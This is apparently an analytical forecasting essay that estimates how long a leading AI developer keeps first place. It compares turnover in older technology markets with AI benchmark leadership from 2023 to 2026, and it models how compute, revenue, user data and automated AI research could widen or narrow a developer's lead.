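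That average understates how long leaders stay in front, because Tellis and colleagues divided the years of data for each market by the number of leaders, even if the last one was still leading when the data ended. For spreadsheets, they divided 14 years by two leaders, Lotus and Excel, to get an average of seven years, although Excel was still in front. They also left out microprocessors and Mac spreadsheets, where the lead never changed.

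Counting the changes directly avoids both problems. Databases are excluded because they had no clear leader. The other 18 markets have 166 years of data, which gives 148 year-to-year steps. The leading product changed 22 times, but one change was from DOS to Windows, both made by Microsoft, so the leading company changed about 21 times. That is a hazard of 14.2% a year (21/148), which gives a leader a 54% chance of lasting four years.

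To find out why the lead changed, Tellis and colleagues scored each product's quality from magazine reviews and looked at every case in which one brand overtook another in market share, even if not for first place. In 88% of the 34 cases, the brand that moved ahead either already had the better product or had recently overtaken its rival on quality. For example, Excel passed Lotus on quality in 1989 and on market share in 1993. On average, a product took the market lead about two years after becoming the best.

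This evidence was surprising because many economists had expected network effects to protect weaker products. Tellis and colleagues suggest that network effects can also help a better product, because some buyers choose on quality and switch first, and buyers who want the same program as their colleagues follow as more of those colleagues switch. In a commentary titled *Quality May Not Win*, Ratchford (2009) nevertheless called the evidence compelling for software.

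In 8 of the 16 markets where Tellis and colleagues list a succession of leaders, the last leader was a Microsoft product: Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Internet Explorer, Publisher, Project, Windows or Windows NT. Each of these markets on its own shows a leader losing its place, but together they show one company becoming dominant. An AI developer could likewise lose the lead in one use of its models while gaining it in several others.

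### Eight markets compared

The table includes markets in which a leader has held on for decades, because listing only fallen leaders would exaggerate turnover. The dates for spreadsheets and word processors come from Tellis and colleagues. No single study covers the newer markets, so their dates come from general industry history and are approximate.

| Market | First leader | Lost first place | Next leader | How long the next leader lasted |
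|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC spreadsheets | Lotus 1-2-3 | 1993 | Excel | 33 years so far |
| PC word processors | WordStar | 1989 | WordPerfect | 4 years, then Word |
| Web browsers | Mosaic | About 1995 | Netscape | About 3 years, then Internet Explorer |
| Web search | Yahoo | About 2003 | Google | 23 years so far |
| Mobile phones | Motorola | 1998 | Nokia | 14 years, then Samsung |
| Social networks | Friendster | 2004 | MySpace | 4 years, then Facebook |
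| Home game consoles | Atari | About 1985 | Nintendo | About 10 years, then Sony |
| Cloud computing | Amazon | Still leads | None | Amazon has led for 20 years |

Excel and Word are still first by revenue, although a count of users would have to include Google's free alternatives.

In three of these markets, the second leader stayed ahead for four years or less, but the third led for much longer. Internet Explorer led for about 14 years before Chrome passed it in 2012, Facebook has led for 18, and Word for 33. Somebody watching social networks in 2008 might reasonably have expected Facebook to lose its lead quickly, as Friendster and MySpace had. A run of short leads early in a market is therefore weak evidence that later leads will also be short.

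Network effects help explain why Facebook lasted, but MySpace had them too. *First In, First Out?* (Srinivasan, Lilien and Rangaswamy, 2004) studied 45 office products and consumer durables and found that network effects shortened pioneers' survival overall, with exceptions for more radical and more technologically intense products. Network effects seem to favour whichever company is ahead when most people join, which often isn't the early leader.

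Switching costs protect a leader more reliably. A company that has built its systems on Amazon's cloud may need months of engineering work to leave. In spreadsheets, these costs fell once programs could read one another's files, which Tellis and colleagues think may have helped Excel overtake Lotus. But low switching costs don't guarantee turnover. Google has led search for more than two decades even though trying another search engine takes seconds, helped by the quality of its results and by payments to be the default on phones and browsers.

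A new generation of products gives rivals their best opening, because customers have to choose again. Nokia led in phones with keypads and lost its lead after touchscreen smartphones arrived. Console makers face the same risk every few years. *Why Quality May Not Always Win* (Gretz and Basuroy, 2013) uses data on US video games from 1995 to 2007 to study how the influence of quality and network effects changes over a generation's life cycle.

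Disk drive makers competed over many product generations to store more data in the same space. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. One explanation is that a leader's new drive mostly replaces its own sales, while a follower's takes sales from others. Companies just behind the leader tended to catch up, but those far behind were more likely to leave the industry. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers disk drives from 1977 to 1997, found that leaders kept their position in mature generations, while small firms that pioneered a new generation sold their own inventions.

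The hazard of a change in leader depends on whether a new AI model counts as a new generation or as a routine improvement. It should be closer to that of software in the 1990s if customers reconsider their supplier with every major release, and closer to that of cloud computing if they build their work around one developer's agents.

### Choosing the reference class

The highest yearly hazard below is about ten times the lowest, so the choice of hazard matters more than any refinement of the arithmetic.

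| Markets | Yearly hazard | Chance of leading four years later |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer brands, most stable group (Golder, Irwin and Mitra) | 1.3% | 95% |
| Japanese manufacturing (Sutton) | 4.8% | 82% |
| Consumer brands, least stable group (Golder, Irwin and Mitra) | 5.6% | 79% |
| Post-war pioneers (Golder and Tellis) | 13% | 57% |
| Personal computer products (Tellis and colleagues) | 14% | 54% |

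The figure for Japan counts only cases in which the original runner-up overtook the leader, so the true hazard is slightly higher.

The rates of leadership change in consumer markets are probably too low for AI. Golder, Irwin and Mitra excluded products that had declined dramatically, such as typewriters and fountain pens, so their rates omit leaders that fell with those markets. Underwood was the leading typewriter brand in 1923, and its revenue was about equal to IBM's in 1937. By 1957, IBM's revenue was about 15 times as large. An AI developer could fall in the same way if something else replaced the kind of model it is best at making.

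Many consumer products also change very little. Golder's NYU Stern article *What History Teaches Us about the Endurance of Brands* attributes Wrigley's long lead partly to how little chewing gum had changed. Frontier AI models, by contrast, change very quickly. Golder, Irwin and Mitra included nearly 50 categories of technology products, but their overall rates combine these with food and soap.

The most damaging mistake is to choose cases after seeing how they turned out. For years, marketing textbooks repeated that 19 of 25 brands that led in 1923 still led in 1983. Golder checked the original 1923 book and found that it covered 100 categories, from which *Advertising Age* had picked 25 that showed lasting leadership. In the full set, only 23% of 97 leaders were still first in 1997, and 28% had failed. The hand-picked cases imply that leaders lose their position at a rate of about 0.5%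 a year, compared with about 2% for the full set.

Even the full set is limited because the 1923 researchers asked 1,024 students which brand came to mind first, rather than measuring sales. Brands with stronger early leads were much more likely to stay first. Of the 19 brands in the most dominant group, 42% were still first in 1997, compared with 15% of the 27 in the group with the weakest leads.

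Even experts on survivorship bias can be misled by it. In an undated article for MarketingProfs, Tellis and Golder warned that looking only at surviving companies distorts our picture of the past, then offered AOL as an example of an enduring leader. AOL dominated dial-up internet access but faded when broadband replaced it.

Gerstner's comparison with search and Amodei's with cloud computing have this flaw too, because we already know how both markets turned out. In 1999 it would have been hard to say which market would be the better model for a new technology. A forecaster can avoid this by writing down the criteria for a comparable market before choosing examples. For AI, reasonable criteria are a quickly improving product, fast-growing sales and several capable competitors.

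The personal computer markets meet these criteria better than the others. Tellis and colleagues chose them for their expected network effects and available data, so they are less likely to have been picked because their leaders changed often. They are still an imperfect match for AI. Writing a word processor in 1990 cost far less than training a frontier model does now, so an AI leader may face fewer new challengers. But buyers replaced their software about every three years, while many AI customers can change models in a day. The first difference would lower the hazard of losing the lead and the second would raise it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

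A sensible starting range for the yearly chance that the leader loses first place is 10% to 20%, with a central estimate of 14%. At those rates, the company in first place at the end of 2026 has a 64% to 81% chance of staying there until the end of 2028, with a central estimate of 74%. For the end of 2030, the range is 41% to 66%, with a central estimate of 54%. The consumer rate of 79% or more becomes relevant only if AI settles into a mature market before then. None of these figures applies to a developer that can stop its rivals from competing. The early American nuclear monopoly is a closer precedent for that case than any spreadsheet program.

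## How often the lead has changed among AI developers

The lead among AI developers, measured by test scores, has changed far more often than in any of the older markets. Between March 2023 and September 2026, the company with the highest-scoring public model changed nine times, or about 2.6 times a year. Among the older markets, leaders were replaced fastest in personal computer software, where a typical market had one change every seven years.

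The comparison is a little unfair, because the software figure measures sales and the AI figure measures quality. The lead in AI sales has changed less often than the lead in quality. OpenAI had the higher revenue in 2025, and Anthropic passed it in 2026.

### One score from many tests

The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single test stays useful over several years of progress, so Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests. Different models take different tests, but there is enough overlap to work out which tests are harder.

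Each AI model has one unknown capability, *C*. Each test has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score on a test, from 0 to 1, is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one with 160 should score 88%, and one with 170 should score 98%. The test separates the first two models well but the last two badly, so the index needs harder tests to tell the best models apart. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the results.

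The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier kind of model. A one-point lead used to equal two months of progress and now equals less than four weeks.

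A model needs results from at least four tests to get a score. Developers may publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. Developers can still train a model to do well on particular tests. The index leaves out rankings such as WebDev Arena, where people vote between two models' work, because every result has to fall between 0 and 1. New results affect the whole calculation, so a model's score can change months after its release.

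### Seventeen new leaders, nine changes of company

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times, but it often stayed in the same hands. The newer table from Epoch AI, with data from 1 September 2026, also contains 17 changes. In eight of them a company replaced its own model, and all eight times that company was OpenAI. Grouping the models by developer leaves ten reigns:

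| Developer | In first place from | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
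| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 by 1 September | Claude Fable 5 |

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the top model changed six times before Claude Fable 5 arrived in June 2026. The top company changed only twice in that period, when Google took the lead and lost it 23 days later. From the release of GPT-4 to that of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI had the top score on 86% of days.

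No company has held first place for a full year without interruption. But a company that was first on a randomly chosen day before September 2025 had a 59% chance of being first exactly a year later, because OpenAI kept regaining the lead. Neither Anthropic nor Google was ever first exactly a year after a day it led. The 59% therefore reflects OpenAI's record and is weak evidence about what will happen to Anthropic's lead.

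### Leads smaller than the margin of error

On 1 September 2026 Claude Fable 5 was first with 162.5 points, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7, Claude Opus 5 with 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 161.1. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the other three scores. If the errors in the top two scores were independent and roughly normal, the chance that Claude Fable 5 is better than GPT-5.5 Pro would be about 61%.

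It isn't certain that Anthropic took the lead in June. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had topped the index with 161 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 160. Epoch AI's study of how long leaders last, which used data up to June, has GPT-5.5 Pro still ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0. The September data put Claude Fable 5 ahead again, because the estimates had changed although the models had not.

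The same doubt applies to most of the record, because the ranges of the old and new leaders overlap in all but one of the nine changes of company. The exception is o1-mini, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points. GPT-4 had led for a long time when Claude 3 Opus overtook it by only 0.3 points. Epoch AI acknowledges that several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The best developer therefore probably changed fewer than nine times in actuality.

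### Why GPT-4 lasted so long

If every leading model faced the same constant hazard, a seven-week median would imply a chance of staying on top for a year of

(1/2)^(52/7) ≈ 0.6%

Yet one of the 18 models that have led came within two weeks of doing so. That alone doesn't rule out a constant hazard, which would give about a 10% chance of at least one such reign among 18 models.

A constant hazard explains the other reigns less well. It implies that a quarter of the 16 completed reigns since GPT-4, or about four, should last more than 14 weeks, and that another quarter should end within three weeks. No reign did either, as the shortest lasted 22 days and the longest, o1's, lasted 98 days, or exactly 14 weeks. Preparing a new model takes months, so the risk to a leader is probably low just after a release and then rises as its rivals' next models, or its own, become due.

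GPT-4 was about five points ahead of the best model that any rival released in 2023, Anthropic's Claude Instant, which scored 121. At the pace of progress at the time, a five-point gain took ten months. In September 2026, the best model led its closest rival by less than one point, or about three weeks of progress. This fits Sutton's finding that narrow leads in Japanese manufacturing disappeared early and wide ones lasted.

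The 0.6% is therefore too high for a leader with a one-point advantage and much too low for one with a five-point advantage. The chance of a year-long lead by 2030 depends mostly on whether a developer opens another gap like GPT-4's, and the seventeen short leads provide little evidence of how likely that is.

### How long rivals take to catch up

A model's time in first place understates its developer's lead when another of the developer's own models overtakes it. OpenAI's o3 was first for only 55 days, but no rival matched its score until Gemini 3 Pro arrived after 216 days. (xAI's Grok 4 had come within 0.2 points after 84 days.) Rivals have matched 17 of the 18 leading models in the September table, taking a median of 96 days.

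None of these models would have met the condition for a 12-month capability lead. GPT-4 came closest, missing it by two weeks. If Claude 3 Opus had scored half a point lower, no rival would have matched GPT-4 until Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, and GPT-4 would have met the condition. A forecaster could fairly count the record as one near miss in three and a half years.

Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points. These averages don't fit together well, because eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore better treated as the low end of the lag. There is also some evidence that developers of open-weight models train harder for the tests, which would make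 the true gap larger than the gap in scores.

Every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14, but the models it covered go up only to December 2025. The September 2026 table allows an update:

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
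| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 |

The average is about six and a half months, so the lag has hardly changed. The lag may be slightly longer, because the table leaves out models that no Chinese developer has matched yet. GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, was still unmatched on 1 September after nearly six months. The best Chinese model on that date was Moonshot's Kimi K3, five points below Claude Fable 5.

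The three-month lag between leading companies matters more for forecasting whether one developer will dominate than the lag between Chinese developers and the leader, because the leader would still have two American rivals close behind if every Chinese developer disappeared.

### From September to December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it was released in July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's new flagship model, Claude Fable 5.1, above it. Eight days later, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on both of Artificial Analysis's main indices.

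The tie depended on which tests went into the index. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI's own published figures, which used an earlier version of the index, put GPT-6 Astra fourth with 61.2 points, behind Claude Fable 5.1 (65.7), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis ranked second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic was first or tied for first in each of these snapshots from July to November, although another developer could have led briefly between them. If Anthropic has also led the Epoch index since June, that lead is now about six months old, which is similar to OpenAI's longer leads since GPT-4 and too short to suggest that the pattern has changed.

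### Models that outsiders can't test

Both indices rank models that outsiders can use. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, many employees no longer believed the companies could release the strongest of these safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

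Public scores can therefore be wrong even about who is ahead. Suppose one company keeps a finished model to itself for *d*₁ months before releasing it, and its rival does so for *d*₂ months. Then

true lead = public lead + *d*₁ − *d*₂

If two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model six months before release and the other two months before, the first is four months ahead. Equal delays would cancel out, but outsiders don't know either delay, and the uncertainty is at least as large as the three months rivals typically need to catch up.

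Epoch AI's data can't fill this gap. Its database lists a few unreleased systems, such as Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but has no score for that one. By 1 September no public model had beaten the record set in June, which was by then almost three points below Epoch AI's fitted trend. This is the one weak hint that developers were already holding models back, but the record was still inside the 90% range, so chance could easily explain the shortfall.

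The problem will get worse if companies release less. It matters most if AI speeds up AI research, because a developer can use its best internal model for research without ever selling it. A long tie on public tests would then be poor evidence that the developers are level. The most useful extra evidence would be the date each company finished training a model, which an outside evaluator with access to both companies could check.

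### The lead in revenue

Revenue hasn't followed test scores. OpenAI had the top score on the Epoch index on all but 23 days between mid-April 2025 and June 2026. But Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic was already ahead in business spending on model access in 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in total revenue. Businesses may be paying for something that a general index measures badly, such as a coding agent's reliability over a long task. Sales followed quality in personal computer software, but among AI developers the company with the lower score was gaining customers, so a lead on the index is a poor guide to who will have the most revenue.

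The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as a cost. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI counts only the share that Microsoft passes on. If half of Anthropic's sales went through cloud companies that kept 20% of the price, switching to OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's reported revenue by 10%, which could erase a narrow lead over OpenAI.

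Revenue headlines often use an annualised figure, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, this is far more than it earned over the past year, so Anthropic could pass OpenAI on annualised revenue months before it had earned more over any 12-month period. The rules for the question about model revenue avoid both problems.

One change of revenue leader in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT is too little evidence to replace the estimate from older markets. If the chance of a change each year were 14%, as in personal computer software, there would be a 45% chance of at least one change in four years. If it were 25%, there would be a 68% chance. Since that is only 1.5 times as likely, the change is slight evidence for the higher rate, and 10% to 20% a year remains a reasonable starting point for revenue, though it is far too low for test scores.

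## What could make one developer's lead grow

Rivals have usually caught up with the leader's test scores within a few months, so anyone who expects one developer to dominate by 2030 needs a reason why a future lead would grow. The usual reasons are that size lowers costs, revenue pays for more chips, users supply data, and AI can take over the research.

### Scale and computing power

Training a frontier model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than several could. If training costs *F* and each unit of use costs *c*, one developer can supply *Q* units for *F* + *cQ*. Two developers would spend 2*F* + *cQ* between them, because each must train a model. On this simple view of costs, frontier AI is a natural monopoly. Researchers at the policy institute RAND examined that possibility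 in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024).

Several developers can still survive if the market is large enough to pay for the duplicated training. In the simple Cournot case, each of *n* identical developers earns 4*M*/(*n* + 1)² before training costs, where *M* is what a monopolist would earn before those costs. Suppose *M* is $100 billion a year. If training costs each developer $20 billion a year, three can cover their costs, since each earns $25 billion. A fourth would reduce each developer's earnings to $16 billion. If training costs each developer $50 billion a year, only one can cover its costs, because two would earn $44 billion each.

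The number of developers that survive therefore depends on whether training costs grow faster than the market. Sutton argued in *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) that companies in research-heavy industries often spend more on research as their market grows, so a larger market doesn't necessarily support more competitors. But the cost formula assumes that the leader can serve every customer, and a developer whose data centres are full can't take customers from its rivals, however low its average cost.

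Large developers can also train better models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to try to separate the effect of computing power from that of private know-how. Computing power explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the latest period studied, used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in the earliest. Improvements in methods across the whole field were worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They conclude that a company is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to computing power than its rivals.

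That comparison explains why GPT-4.5 beat a model from 2023, but the estimates for individual developers are more useful for comparing two leading developers at the same moment. Using OpenAI's methods instead of small developers' methods was worth about a 10-fold increase in computing power, and using Anthropic's was worth about a 9-fold increase. The margin of error is far larger than the difference between the two, so there was no clear sign that either company had valuable methods the other lacked. But the study leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of the compute behind many closed models, so it could have missed a more recent secret method.

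An advantage in computing power also gives a smaller lead than it might seem. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, doubling the compute would raise a score of 80% to about 83.5%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or doubles every seven months. If both developers' stocks grow at that rate, one with half the leader's computing power stays seven months behind in chips. The lead grows only if the leader's stock grows at a faster rate than its rivals' stocks.

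### Revenue that buys the next model

A developer with more revenue can buy more chips, train a better model and earn still more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model of AI progress and point out that it can run inside a single company.

Suppose the leader earns $100 billion a year and the follower $50 billion, and each spends half its revenue on chips. The leader's stock of chips will approach twice the follower's and then stay at that ratio. To widen the ratio further, the leader has to keep taking customers from the follower.

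The best objection to the idea that higher revenue helps a leader extend its lead is that followers can spend more on AI than they earn from it. Google can fund Gemini with profits from search, and independent developers can raise money from investors who care about future revenue. OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic in 2025, yet Anthropic overtook it in 2026.

Followers could also lose outside funding. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that AI labs have to raise another $20 billion every year. If investors decided that a follower could no longer win, it would have to rely on its own revenue, and the loop would strongly favour the leader.

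### Whether leaders try harder than followers

A leader with more money won't necessarily spend more of it on research, though Gilbert and Newbery (1982) gave the classic argument that it will, in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*. Suppose again that a monopolist earns $100 billion and that two equal competitors would earn $44 billion each. An inventor is selling a technology that would let a newcomer into the market. The newcomer would pay up to $44 billion for it, and the monopolist would pay up to $56 billion, which is what it would lose if the newcomer got in. The monopolist outbids the newcomer because competition would cut the industry's total profit from $100 billion to $88 billion.

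Reinganum (1983) showed in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that this result can reverse when money buys only a chance of succeeding first. Suppose the next product will earn its inventor $100 billion a year and make the old product worthless. The leader and a newcomer are then competing for the same prize, but the leader collects $30 billion a year from the old product until one of them succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. In Lerner's study of disk drive makers, companies behind the leader innovated more than the leader did, which fits this pattern.

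AI research is closer to Reinganum's case than to an auction, because no amount of spending guarantees the best model. But an AI leader gains little by waiting, because rivals will make its model obsolete within months anyway, and a growing market makes the next model worth much more than the last. OpenAI replaced its own top-ranked model eight times in three years.

*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) studies whether the gap between two companies widens over a long contest. In the model, the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the companies' combined profit, although other forces, such as the cost of research, can outweigh this. In the example above, a monopolist earns $100 billion and two equal companies earn $89 billion between them. The leader therefore gains more by pulling away than the follower gains by catching up, so the gap tends to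 widen.

If one company specialises in coding agents and the other in consumer chatbots, and they earn $120 billion between them when both are strong, the gap between them tends to narrow. Anthropic and OpenAI specialised in roughly this way in 2026. If their products become interchangeable, customers will pay less at first, but the leader will have a stronger reason to extend its lead.

### Data from users

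Many people in the industry expect the most popular model to improve fastest because its users supply the most feedback. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, turned this idea into a model. A developer's stock of useful data, *D*, changes at the rate

*ηQ* − *μD*

where *Q* is the amount of use, *η* is how much useful data each unit of use yields, and *μ* is how quickly old data loses its value. The ratio *η*/*μ* measures the strength of the loop. Zhang and Zhang simulated a market with four developers, one of which started with 10% more data. When the ratio was below about 1.5, this advantage faded and the HHI settled near 2,500. When it was higher, the leader ended up with the whole market.

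Forecasters can't use the threshold of 1.5. Zhang and Zhang chose the ratio of 1.2 in their main case, which leads to lasting competition, without measuring it. Their formula also contradicts their simulation. With the main case's values, the formula gives about 1.6 for the force driving developers apart and 0.6 for the force pulling them together, so it predicts a monopoly where the simulation predicts stable competition.

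The simulations also show that a developer can easily win or lose a market. Simulated customers care so much about quality that a developer whose model is 10% more capable attracts about 27% more of them than an equally priced rival. When one developer raised its research spending by half, it took nearly the whole market within five years, even though the data loop was below the threshold. When the leader stopped doing research, it lost nearly all its customers within three years.

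The strongest evidence against a data monopoly is that Anthropic overtook OpenAI even though ChatGPT has long had more users than any other chatbot. But feedback from chatbot users may be less valuable than feedback from coding agents, where a developer can often check automatically whether the code works. Anthropic's lead in coding is therefore a better test than OpenAI's lead in chatbots of whether usage data makes a lead grow.

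### Five times faster and still three months ahead

Automated AI research could widen a gap much faster than any of these other mechanisms. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader. On 1 January the leader's AI systems take over most of its research, and its progress becomes five times as fast. The follower continues at the old speed until 1 April, when it reaches the leader's 1 January position. It then automates its own research and becomes five times as fast too.

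The table measures progress in months at the old speed, counting from the point at which a developer automates its research.

| Date | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 February | 5 | −2 | 7 |
| 1 March | 10 | −1 | 11 |
| 1 April | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 July | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The gap grows from 3 to 15 months of old-speed progress, but the lag stays at 3 months. On 1 July, the follower is where the leader was on 1 April. In general, a lag of *L* months and a speed-up of *s* produce a gap of *s* × *L* months of old-speed progress.

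The top score on the Epoch index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lead is a gap of about 3.5 points. If progress were five times faster, the same lead would be a gap of about 17.5 points, which is larger than the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, released ten months apart. A leader that far ahead might win most of the customers who need the best model. It still wouldn't have a 12-month capability lead, because the follower would match each of its models after three months.

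Even unlimited acceleration wouldn't change the lag if the follower took the same path three months later. The lag grows only if the follower moves more slowly than the leader did at the same stage. Suppose automation makes the leader *s*₁ times as fast and the follower *s*₂ times as fast. The follower will match what the leader achieved *t* months after automating its research with a lag of

*L* + (*s*₁/*s*₂ − 1) × *t*

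If the leader becomes five times as fast and the follower only three times as fast, the follower will be 12 months behind on results that the leader achieves 13.5 months after automating. If the follower becomes four times as fast, the lag doesn't reach 12 months until 36 months after the leader automates.

Given these delays, a leader that automated its research on 1 January 2027 and had a five-to-three speed advantage would produce the first such result in mid-February 2028. It would have a 12-month lead only if its rival failed to match that result until mid-February 2029, which is after the 2028 deadline. For the forecast to resolve yes by then, the leader would need a larger speed advantage or a rival that couldn't automate its research at all.

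### Whether improvements feed on themselves

A fivefold speed-up might increase further, because better AI researchers could build even better ones. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, which makes later progress harder. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked which effect would be stronger if a developer had only its existing chips.

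Whether a developer's software progress accelerates depends on how many times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Call this number *r*, and suppose that software twice as efficient lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. For example, if the first doubling in efficiency takes 12 months and *r* is 2, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. If *r* is 0.5, those three take 24, 48 and 96 months.

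Eth and Davidson found that AI software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies that *r* is above 1. If so, a developer that fully automated its research might build dramatically better systems within months. But Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers. Those researchers also had more chips to experiment with every year, so some of the progress may have come from the added computing power.

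Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as part of research effort. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared and is rising. A 14-point gain would make research 3.3 times as productive at 9% a point, and 7.1 times as productive at 15%.

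By this estimate, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, while Naam calculated 5 to 10 times. Neither figure is reliable enough to rule out a self-sustaining loop by 2028. The pace of progress can't show whether the loop is self-sustaining either, because in the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be fast without being self-sustaining and can become self-sustaining before it visibly speeds up.

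Even a loop that sustains itself at first may not last. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by only about half, and further progress depends on the stage that AI didn't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also warn that AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as much at the work customers pay for. A developer with a large lead inside its own laboratory might then have a much smaller one in the market.

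### Chips for experiments

The most serious objection to a rapid acceleration in AI progress is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current and former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that 30 digital copies replaced each employee and that each copy could think 30 times as fast as a human. This would increase a company's supply of thinking 900-fold. The researchers guessed that overall progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast, mainly because experiments would still take time and computing power.

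Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps less if small experiments are misleading. One researcher Forethought interviewed pointed out that some techniques work only on large models. For example, training on human feedback might not have improved GPT-2, although it worked well with GPT-3.

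A shortage of chips would slow everyone's research, but it could also make the lag grow. If several developers have equally good AI researchers, the one with the most computing power can run the most experiments. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a leader with 2.8 times as many chips as its follower would have the five-to-three advantage in the example above. A shortage therefore makes a lasting leader more likely, even though it makes runaway progress less likely.

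The leader also has to divide its chips between research and customers. Ten of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues raised this trade-off, and one suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries. A developer with fewer customers could use a larger share of its chips for research, if its investors would pay for them.

### What researchers expect

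Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only six raised the concentration of power, including one who feared that whoever automated research first would gain permanent control over AI development. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these numbers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

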